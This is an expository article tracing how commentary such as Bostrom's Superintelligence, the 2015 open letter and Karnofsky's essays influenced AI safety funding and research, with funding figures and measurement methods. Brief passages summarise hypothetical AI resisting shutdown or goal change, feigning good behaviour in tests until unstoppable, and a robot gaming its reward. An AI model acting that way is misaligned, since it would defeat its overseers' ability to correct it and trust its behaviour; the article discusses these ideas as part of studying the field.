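# How public commentary shapes AI safety's priorities, funding and recruitment, and how its influence has been measured

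## How commentary could move a research field, and what can be measured

AI safety is the field that studies how to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Its technical researchers test what AI models can do, try to work out how they produce their outputs, and look for training methods that keep them under human control. Its policy researchers and advocates work on laws, standards and international agreements. Many people in the field worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Much of the field's early staff and money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

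Public commentary, meaning writing, speech or video about AI risk for people beyond the author's own research group, has accompanied AI safety research from early on. It includes books, essays, forum posts, open letters and podcasts. Commentators often hope to influence which risks get attention, who works on them and who funds the work. How far they succeed is hard to tell, because AI systems improved quickly over the same years, and that alone could have changed many minds.

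### The size of the field and its funders

Nobody has a reliable count of the people working on AI safety. *How to make a difference*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts the number working on AI alignment and control (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and containing them if they do not) at "probably around 1,000". Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told a reader of his newsletter that he was confident the number doing this kind of work was in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands, and that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates, which were still unpublished. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated staffing at the AI companies and suggested that the people focused on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

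A count of staff at about 115 known organisations gave roughly 1,100 full-time workers in September 2025, about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. A similar count for 2022 gave about 400. Counts like these probably leave out more people than they wrongly include. They miss academics who do relevant work without calling it AI safety, and they include some people at broad institutes who mostly study other things.

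Part of the disagreement is about which work counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a simple definition that includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Work on biased algorithms or breaches of privacy therefore counts. They find that people in the field often speak and act as if it were narrower, focusing on catastrophes from future systems and treating other topics as marginal. They argue that this boundary has practical effects because it influences research priorities and determines whom the public and policymakers regard as experts. Commentary can therefore change the field by changing what people think it is for, even if nobody changes jobs.

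Funding is easier to trace. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, and in 2025 one funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), gave over $400 million. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. Coefficient's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and Coefficient expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The two figures for 2025 differ because they cover different sets of grants.

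The broadest recent overview is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from a platform on which donors fund projects in public. These are its six largest funders by expected giving in 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 |
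| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 10 |

Grants from the thirteen funders on the list total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. These totals are rough, since many entries are best guesses and some money appears twice when one funder gives through another. The list covers only grants, so it excludes the salaries that AI companies and governments pay their own safety staff.

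Few individuals fund these institutions. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supply most of Coefficient's money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and he and Moskovitz together paid for its main round of 2026. A single funding decision can also support a whole organisation. Kairos, which supports AI safety groups at universities, raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years of work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists repeated grants from Coefficient on its *Funders* page, including one of $22.7 million in October 2026.

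### From an audience to a research agenda

For a piece of commentary to change what the field studies, several things usually have to happen in order.

1. Reach: people see or hear it.
2. Belief: some of them change their minds about how serious a danger is, what would help, or how soon it might arrive. Estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability go by the name of timelines.
3. Action: some of those people apply for a job or a course, donate, or sign a letter.
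4. Allocation: employers and funders decide who gets the jobs and grants.
5. Research: the people with jobs and grants study something that the field would otherwise have neglected, or drop something that it would have pursued.

Most people who see a piece of commentary never go on to work in the field. Suppose a video reaches a million people, 2% of them change their minds, 1% of those apply for work in the field, and 5% of the applicants get a post. The field gains ten people, which is noticeable if it has a thousand, but a tiny share of the million viewers.

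Commentary can have a much larger effect if its audience includes someone who allocates money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026), a managing director at Coefficient Giving, told prospective applicants that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Coefficient Giving reports that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and that it approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. An essay with 500 readers could matter more than the video if two of them work on the same grant.

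Grantmakers are also unusually exposed to commentary because reading is part of their work. According to 80,000 Hours, they follow new writing to find people with interesting ideas, then ask what those people would do with more money. Formal cost-effectiveness estimates play a smaller part in AI safety than in some other areas of philanthropy. Grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, the record of similar grants and conversations with colleagues. A persuasive argument can therefore influence their decisions more easily than if they followed a fixed formula.

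Some commentators help decide which projects get funded. Manifund listed fifteen confirmed evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a funding round that expected to distribute about $45 million in late 2026. They included Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, both widely read bloggers, whose opinions can influence funding without persuading any readers. Funding can also increase commentary. Coefficient's open call for fieldbuilding proposals covers media projects, and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, runs a programme that pays people who make content about AI safety. Commentary and funding may therefore rise together because the funding paid for the commentary.

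How much someone drawn in by commentary can help depends on what the field lacks. Muehlhauser argues that it lacks grantmakers, and that without them millions of dollars go unspent for another year. Alexander objected in the comments that he could name five organisations able to absorb an extra $10 million each, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes millions using temporary evaluators who look into applicants for a month or two. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular organisations but gave general reasons why a group that Coefficient thinks well of can still be short of money: it may want to diversify its donors, its extra spending may fall below Coefficient's bar for funding, or it may be waiting for staff to assess it. He also said that designing new projects and finding founders takes much more time than judging applications. If Muehlhauser is right, commentary does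 more by attracting a capable grantmaker than by attracting another donor, though on Alexander's view a new donor could do a good deal immediately.

Commentary may have little effect on people who control large sums, because they have private information and expert colleagues and can watch the technology for themselves. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmaking attributes her shorter timelines largely to progress in AI capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write code, the revenue of AI companies and her own daily use of the systems. She names no book or essay. She also mentions that many experts have moved towards earlier dates, and commentary may have influenced them, but it is unclear from her account whether it did.

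### Framing effects, echo chambers and hype

A framing effect is a change in people's judgement caused by how someone presents an issue. For example, readers may respond differently to "a one in ten chance of catastrophe" and "a nine in ten chance of avoiding catastrophe", even though both carry the same information. A reader who changes her mind because she learns a new fact is showing ordinary persuasion, not a framing effect.

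An echo chamber is a group whose members hear mostly from one another, so outsiders rarely challenge their shared beliefs. A group can agree without being an echo chamber, because people who examine strong evidence separately will often reach the same conclusion. The beliefs shared in an echo chamber may be true, but its members lose one of the usual ways of finding out if they are false.

Hype consists of claims about a technology's power or danger that go beyond the evidence available at the time. Warnings can be hype as easily as sales talk can. Whether a claim later proves true doesn't affect whether it was hype.

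### Ways of measuring influence

Audience counts cover the first step. Publishers count sales, platforms count views and listeners, and monitoring firms count press mentions. A sale does not mean that anyone read the book, and one person may account for several views. Video can be measured more finely in viewer-minutes (one minute of one person's watching time), which at least distinguish a full viewing from a glance. None of these figures shows who was in the audience, which is a serious gap in a field where about a hundred people work for the main funders.

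Self-report surveys ask people who have already acted, for instance by taking a job in the field, what influenced them. Open Philanthropy once ran a large survey of this kind. The answers identify influences that audience counts would miss, such as a remark from a friend. But people more readily recall vivid or respectable influences, and the surveys leave out anyone whom a book put off, because they sample only people who acted.

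A before-and-after survey measures changes in belief by asking the same people the same questions before and after an exposure, such as a course or a film. Suppose 50% of an audience call AI a serious danger before seeing a film and 60% do so a month later. If the share in the general public rose by six points over that month because of alarming news, the film may account for only four of the ten points. Without a comparison group, researchers can't separate the film's effect from that of the news. Respondents may also guess which answer the organisers would like.

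Survey experiments solve the comparison problem. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read different texts, often including an irrelevant one, and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the texts. These experiments provide the best available evidence on framing effects. But they measure beliefs, usually a few minutes after reading, among people the researchers asked to pay attention. They don't show whether anyone acts differently a year later.

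Sample size also limits the experiments. With 1,000 people in each of two groups and opinion split almost evenly, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 4.4 percentage points. If all of a thousand AI safety workers took part, 500 in each group, it would be about 6 points. Experimenters therefore study the general public, and we can only guess whether their results apply to grantmakers.

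Pollsters can track belief across a whole population by repeating a question over several years. The trend can be informative without showing what caused it, since a popular book may come out in the same month as a new AI model and a government hearing. Polls are also too imprecise to detect changes of mind in small audiences. A book that sells 100,000 copies in the United States reaches about 0.04% of adults, while a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so every reader could change their mind without visibly affecting the poll.

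To study the last step, researchers count how often topics appear in published papers, follow citations, and map who writes with whom. They can also check whether a group mainly cites its own members, which helps test the suspicion that it is an echo chamber. But a citation may be a courtesy, and a topic may spread because a new model made it easier to study rather than because of commentary. Work inside companies often never becomes public, so these methods miss it.

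Allocation is the step where persuading a few people would matter most, but it has the poorest records. Grant databases list recipients and amounts, but incompletely. Manifund found that Coefficient's public database omitted the funder's $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Funders publish their reasons even less often. One exception is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which withdrew a grant recommendation in October 2026 and cited the recipient's public statements as the reason.

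### Counterfactual influence: a worked example

Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened after a piece of commentary and what would have happened without it. Grantmakers face the same comparison when they ask whether a project would have found money anyway. In an example from 80,000 Hours, two researchers leaving a major AI company both had other job offers, and they probably wouldn't have started their new organisation if the grant had come more slowly.

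Suppose 200 people join the field in a year, and 80 of them, or 40%, name a certain book when a survey asks what drew them in. We would need to know who would have joined without the book before we could say that it caused 40% of recruitment.

Suppose that 56 of the 80 would have joined that year anyway, through a friend, a course or another book, and the other 24 would not have. Of the 120 who did not name the book, 6 joined only because a friend who had read it persuaded them, and the other 114 would have joined without it. Another 10 people, who never appear in the survey, would have joined but read the book, found it off-putting and stayed away. Without the book, the field would have gained 56 + 114 + 10 = 180 people instead of 200. The book's net effect is therefore 20 recruits, or 10% of the total, although 40% of recruits named it.

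The book's net effect could also be larger than the survey figure. If 70 people rather than 6 had joined through friends who had read the book, its net effect would have been 84 recruits, or 42%. Causal shares also don't have to add up to 100%. A recruit who needed both the book and a friend's encouragement would not have joined if either had been missing, so she counts in full toward both shares.

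Everything so far assumes that the field had room for everyone who applied. If funders had money for exactly 200 posts and 1,000 people applied, the field would have hired 200 people with or without the book. But the book could still have changed who was hired, and through them what the field studied.

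## Bostrom's Superintelligence, the 2015 open letter and Elon Musk's first grants

In early 2014 only a few small institutes studied how to keep advanced AI under human control, and university researchers had no grants competition that covered the subject. By March 2015 about 300 teams had applied to one. In the months between, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger, several famous people also warned about it, and thousands of people signed an open letter. Many people took part in more than one of these events, so the effects of each event are hard to separate.

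### The book and the warnings

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in July 2014. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in almost every area. A machine as good as human researchers at designing AI could help to design a better one, which could design a better one still, perhaps very quickly. High intelligence would not guarantee good aims, because a capable system could in principle pursue almost any goal. Yet almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources, to stop people from switching it off and to keep its goal from changing. A superintelligence that wanted only to make paperclips would therefore have reason to take control away from humans, even if it didn't hate them. Tests might not reveal the problem, since a system that understood its situation could behave well until nobody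 could stop it. Bostrom concluded that people must learn to control such a system before they build one, because they may not get a second attempt.

Little of this was new to specialists. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had written online about most of the other steps. But many of Bostrom's readers knew of the danger only from films about hostile robots, and he gave them a book-length academic argument that did not rely on the machines being hostile.

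Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015) repeated the remark when he began to give money. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote in late January 2015 that he was concerned too and did not understand why some people weren't.

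Hawking co-wrote a newspaper article about the risk in May 2014, two months before Bostrom's book came out, so the dates don't support the idea that the book persuaded all three of Hawking, Musk and Gates. Gates spoke about two weeks after Musk pledged his money, so his remark cannot have prompted the pledge.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with Jaan Tallinn and others. In January 2015 it held a private meeting in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, which Musk attended. According to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people attended and Tallinn paid for the meeting. Tallinn had also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, whose director, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), described the guests as AI leaders and researchers from several other disciplines.

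The open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), appeared days later. It is four paragraphs long and much milder than Bostrom's book. The signatories wrote that AI could bring huge benefits and recommended more research on making systems "robust and beneficial", without mentioning extinction or superintelligence. They included the three founders of DeepMind, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun of Facebook, and research leaders at Microsoft and IBM. More than 8,600 people had signed by the end of 2015, and the total is now 11,251.

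The letter's mild wording probably helped attract so many senior researchers, but it also means their signatures don't show that they agreed with Bostrom. A researcher could sign because she wanted safer driverless cars and still think his argument was wrong. LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, both signed and publicly played down the danger from superintelligence.

With the letter came a longer list of research questions. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, developed it with help from people at the meeting. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. They began with economics, including which jobs machines would take over and what governments could do about it. Under law and ethics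 they covered liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. They divided the computer science into four problems:

- Verification: proving that a system meets its formal specification.
- Validity: making sure that a system which meets its specification does not also do something unwanted.
- Security: preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- Control: keeping the ability to correct a system after it starts to operate.

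The document's example of a validity failure is a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible. It can score well by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. The second half of the document covers future systems that might surpass humans at most mental tasks, and again starts with verification. That half is the closest to Bostrom's book, although it reads like a research proposal.

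### Researchers who thought the fear premature

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought people were confusing fast progress in one narrow technique with progress towards machines with their own intentions. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared fear of evil AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars. He also thought this fear distracted from the jobs that automation was likely to destroy.

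Russell replied to Brooks that same month, arguing that the danger did not depend on a machine having a will. A system told to optimise a few quantities will often push all the others to extreme values if that helps. If people care about one of those neglected quantities, the result can be disastrous, and greater capability makes it worse. His reply deals well with the point about malice, since the vacuum cleaner has no intentions either, but it does not show that dangerous systems were close.

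On timing, Russell and colleagues pointed to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. They added that people insure their homes without expecting a fire, so a non-negligible chance of success in AI is enough to justify a modest research budget. The comparison is limited, because home insurance pays out if the house burns down, whereas research done decades early may turn out to be about the wrong kind of machine. A sceptic could therefore accept that the chance is not negligible and still prefer to wait. One of the projects that later won a grant, led by Owen Cotton-Barratt at Oxford, set out to model this trade-off between working early and working later.

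In 2016 Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, when they expected superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Eighty of 193 replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni concluded that the experts did not see a threat. Allan Dafoe and Russell replied that he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, and that many people would consider a danger 30 years away a reason to begin work. They were right about what he had asked, though the survey does suggest that few senior researchers felt any urgency.

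Press coverage often went well beyond what the organisers had claimed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) was a typical headline. When the institute announced the winning projects in July, Tegmark complained that the Terminator scenario distracted people from the real issues, although his campaign had benefited from the support of Musk, who talked about AI in terms of demons.

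### Ten million dollars and 37 projects

Musk announced on 15 January 2015 that he would give the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. The call for proposals followed soon afterwards, alongside the priorities document, and offered about $6 million in a first round. Communications of the ACM reported that the call gave priority to work that would still help if AI greatly exceeded its abilities at the time. Research on near-term problems could qualify if it looked like a first step towards such work.

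Around 300 applicants requested a total of about $100 million, and reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. Open Philanthropy, which was then entering the field, judged that $6 million would not fund all the good proposals, so it added $1,186,000. On 1 July the institute announced 37 grants, of which 32 went to research projects, one to a research centre, and four to conferences and education.

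The Future of Life Institute has given different figures for the total. The figure is about $7 million in Kumar (2015), *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, $7.1 million in the annual report, and $6.5 million in the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The individual awards listed in the annual report add up to $6,704,830. The highest figure is close to the combined amount the two funders made available, so it may be the budget rather than the total awarded.

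The table groups the awards by subject, based on their titles and the summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Several would fit under more than one heading.

| Subject | Grants | Total | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy and forecasting | 5 | $1.79M | 27% | Bostrom's research centre on AI policy |
| Reliability, verification and security | 9 | $1.40M | 21% | Detecting when a system faces something unfamiliar |
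| Human values and moral rules in AI systems | 7 | $1.36M | 20% | Learning people's preferences from their choices |
| Control, explanation and behaviour of AI agents | 7 | $1.05M | 16% | Systems that explain their decisions to people |
| Law, weapons and professional ethics | 4 | $0.56M | 8% | Human control over autonomous weapons |
| Economic effects | 3 | $0.35M | 5% | AI threats to the financial system |
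| Training in reasoning skills | 2 | $0.20M | 3% | A summer programme for students |

Every main heading in the priorities document has at least one matching grant. That is weak evidence that the document determined what people studied, because it was broad enough to cover almost any careful work on AI. Strategy and forecasting received the most money, although they had no heading of their own in the document.

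A better test is how much of the money went to the problem in Bostrom's book. At least eight projects dealt directly with human-level or superhuman AI, and they received about $2.35 million, or 35% of the total. Bostrom's centre accounted for $1.5 million of that, and without it the share falls to about 16%. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) confirms that the centre's money went to two existing institutes, Bostrom's and CSER. Most of the other teams worked on systems like those of the time, which the rules allowed.

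Some winners were also extending work they had already begun. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon proposed to adapt a verification tool he had built, which had already helped to check an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI cited the priorities document in her abstract, but her plan to model AI agents that do not resist correction continued MIRI's existing research. In cases like these, the letter helped to fund work on problems that researchers had already chosen.

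The competition also funded little work on deep learning, which would come to dominate AI. Only one winning title mentions deep networks, and it belongs to Fuxin Li's $121,642 project on predicting when such a network will be wrong. Open Philanthropy noted the gap at the time and suggested a practical cause. Organisers had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, perhaps because the sums no longer justified the effort.

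### What moved the donor

In Kumar's press release, the organisers said that seeing so many researchers agree moved Musk to donate. The release quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and adding that he agreed with them. Musk gave this explanation himself at the time, but it is self-reported influence, and it reached the public through the organisation that had written the letter and received the money.

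Musk was concerned about AI before either the book or the letter appeared. He had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in January 2014, and he told CNBC in June, a month before Bostrom's book came out, that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on a potentially dangerous technology. CSER (2015) described him as one of its advisers when it announced the gift. The letter more plausibly affected when he gave and to whom, because it showed him that respected scientists wanted the research and that an organisation was ready to run a competition.

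Musk might well have spent the money on AI in some other way. In December 2015 he joined Sam Altman and others in founding OpenAI, which set out to build advanced AI. Altman had praised *Superintelligence* on his blog that February as the best thing he had seen on the subject. Readers who took Bostrom's argument seriously could therefore draw very different practical conclusions from it, and building the technology eventually involved far more money than Musk's grants.

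Others had begun to act before the open letter appeared. MIRI was founded in 2000, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and CSER in 2012. DeepMind's founders had asked Google for an ethics board as part of the sale, and in 2011 one of them, Shane Legg, had called AI his number one risk for the century. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had started a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford in December 2014.

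The most useful comparison is with an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI, which Horvitz and Bart Selman chaired in 2008–09. Mainstream researchers discussed some of the same questions there, and no grants competition followed. The later effort had a wealthy donor, a popular book and wide press coverage, which suggests these made a difference. But AI had also improved greatly in six years, and DeepMind's programs had begun to teach themselves video games, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of commentary from those of technical progress.

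The evidence is better for one later step, a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) with some language similar to the institute's. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) traces this language to Russell, who had argued for it after an NSF programme director contacted him partly because of the open letter. Open Philanthropy also wondered whether the letter and grants had contributed to a military research programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence.

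### Whether the grantees stayed

The same 2017 update, written about 18 months into the projects, is the closest thing to an evaluation of the first round. Its verdict is mixed, even though Open Philanthropy was assessing its own grant and the institute's staff reviewed the text before publication. Open Philanthropy judged four projects especially likely to help the field grow. It considered nine more promising and thought they would probably not have happened without the competition. Another eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism who it thought were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had low confidence in its view of which projects were worth funding because it had not studied them in depth.

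By the institute's count, grantees had by then produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Those figures measure activity but don't show how much of it was new. Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some researchers described their usual work as AI safety to win money. It was also surprised by how small the budgets were. Many projects ran for three years on around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. A professor was unlikely to reorganise a laboratory for that amount.

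Most of the grantees who most clearly stayed in AI safety had already shown an interest in it. Russell had co-written the May 2014 article with Hawking, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a new centre he would lead at Berkeley. Paul Christiano, a Berkeley graduate student who received $50,000, was already writing about how to control AI systems and later led alignment research at OpenAI. It is harder to tell whether the grants changed the careers of computer scientists from neighbouring fields or only paid for a few papers.

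The competition may have mattered as much to the people who ran it. Dewey, who helped to administer it, became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of them won grants. Open Philanthropy believes that those four would probably have failed without him. It also thought the experience might have drawn Amodei further into AI safety, though it was not confident of this. In 2016 he was lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, written with Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and three others. The paper became one of the field's most widely cited research agendas. Christiano's grant supported his share of the work, and Steinhardt had received a grant for the summer programme. Amodei co-founded the AI company Anthropic in 2021.

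## How Open Philanthropy changed its mind, and why funders offered prizes for arguments

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 and later led Open Philanthropy, which grew out of it. In 2012 he argued that donors would probably do more good by withholding money from MIRI than by giving it. Three years later, Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to Musk's grants. Unusually for someone who controls large sums, Karnofsky wrote about AI risk both before and after he changed his mind, so readers can check his later explanation against what he said at the time.

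### The 2012 critique

In a 2010 post for GiveWell, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he doubted that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was a good use of a donor's money. His 2012 post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* gave his reasons. He published it on the forum LessWrong because he thought everyone who cared would see it there.

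The institute hoped to develop a theory that would guarantee a superhuman AI system had goals compatible with human ones. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that it succeeded, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the theory. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if somebody switched the system on. People still find mistakes in proofs of cryptographic security after decades of practice, and nobody would have tested this theory by experiment first.

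Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, calculates the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the best action itself. Almost all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected advanced AI to work that way too, and he complained that the institute had never explained why it wouldn't. Some of the institute's supporters told him that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of rivals. He answered that anyone that reckless would also ignore a theory of safe goals, so the remedy was security to stop them.

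Karnofsky also complained about the institute's competence and its lack of endorsements from outside experts. He rejected the argument, common among its supporters, that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction justified a donation. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and generally agreed that either the complaints were correct or the institute had not clearly answered them in writing. He later joined Open Philanthropy and now tries to recruit grantmakers for it.

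### Books, conversations and machine learning

By 2016 Karnofsky had become an advocate. He summarised his reasons in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and gave more detail in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. His most important question had always been why so few people with relevant expertise were worried. In 2012 he assumed that computer scientists had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state, and he guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of them.

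Conversations weakened this assumption first. Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. He got the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, but often had no concrete reason to dismiss it. Open Philanthropy began a brief investigation in January 2014. It also published the transcript of a long discussion with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser from that month. In June, Karnofsky wrote that his best guess was that the field was neglecting something useful, and that if so, he hoped to make it a priority.

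Karnofsky describes the publication of *Superintelligence* and the reaction to it as the most dramatic change. He had skimmed the book before it came out and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and the criticisms struck Karnofsky as weak. He saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. The reception gave him evidence about what experts thought, and by his account the book would have moved him much less if nobody had responded to it.

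Open Philanthropy planned to send representatives to the Puerto Rico conference, and reports from it then convinced him that there were no strong hidden counterarguments. The open letter that followed was worded so broadly that he didn't read it as an endorsement of Bostrom.

Technical progress also helped change Karnofsky's mind, though he ranks it below the evidence about experts. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn a reward, seemed likely to produce an agent sooner than a tool. Deep learning produced systems whose workings people could not easily inspect, which made it harder to imagine a tool that would explain its reasoning to users. He also came to think better of effective altruists and of how MIRI was run.

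This is still self-reported influence, but the 2012 critique and the June 2014 note make it more reliable than most self-reports. They also limit how much of Karnofsky's change of mind can be credited to *Superintelligence*. He was already leaning towards the cause a month before the book went on sale, and deep learning kept improving afterwards. The book and the conference probably brought his decision forward, perhaps by a year or more, but he might well have reached it without them.

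### The decision and the money

In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gave it a 10% or greater chance of arriving within 20 years. Karnofsky judged causes by their importance, how neglected they were, and whether money could help. His biggest doubt about AI risk had been whether money could help, and talking through specific technical problems had reduced it.

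Karnofsky had also worried that other people had noticed the same evidence, and that the field no longer needed Open Philanthropy after Musk's gift. But by 2016 Musk was concentrating on OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size. At first Open Philanthropy mostly committed senior staff time. Karnofsky warned that efforts to publicise the risk had already contributed to inaccurate press coverage and could lead to premature regulation.

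The grants started small. Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) put the total by that October at about $7.5 million, of which $6.7 million went to the 2015 competition and Russell's Berkeley centre. MIRI received $500,000 in 2016, four years after the critique. Karnofsky said at an Open Philanthropy event (2017) that donors had given over $100 million on its recommendation in 2016, excluding gifts to GiveWell's top charities, so AI was still a minor part of the portfolio. Bigger grants followed, including $30 million over three years to OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million in 2019 to found a policy centre at Georgetown University.

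By Karnofsky's account, one person could have this much effect because Open Philanthropy had designed its process to give heavy weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers. He said his own change of mind was a major factor in its taking up AI. The field's dependence on one funder increases the effect of persuading its staff. An essay that led them to redirect 5% of the funder's AI safety grants for 2025 would move about $20 million, twice Musk's whole gift, even if its argument was wrong. To move as much money through small donors, it would need to persuade 20,000 people to redirect $1,000 each.

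### Forecasts written inside the funder

Open Philanthropy's staff also began to publish their own research on how soon advanced AI might come. In a 2020 report known as "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would be able to afford enough computation to train a transformative system. Nobody knew how much that would take, so she used several biological reference points, including the computing power of the human brain and all the computation done by animal brains over evolution. The evolutionary figure was around 10⁴⁵ operations, while GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had needed about 10²³. She weighted the reference points and combined them into a range of estimates. Then she projected how much computation would be available as spending grew, chips became cheaper and better algorithms got more out of each operation. Her central estimate for when the supply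 would meet the requirement was around 2050.

That date now looks much too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander credits Cotra with seeing that growth in computation would drive progress, but finds that she badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed they would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the true rate was closer to 200%. Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computation grew about 10.7 times a year instead of the 3.6 times she projected. If a transformative system needs a trillion times as much effective computation as the best system of 2020, developers would take about 22 years to get there at Cotra's rate and less than 12 at the faster rate. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

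Karnofsky brought this work to a wider audience in 2021 with his blog series *The Most Important Century*. He argued that AI systems able to do the work of scientists could speed up research so much that this century would determine humanity's long-term future. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

The reports clearly described what some important grantmakers believed. Open Philanthropy (2023) later wrote in the rules for an essay contest that its research, including work by Cotra and Karnofsky, broadly represented the views of the judges, who were all employees. It is harder to show that the reports changed any grants, because Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority four years before Cotra's forecast, based on a 10% chance within two decades.

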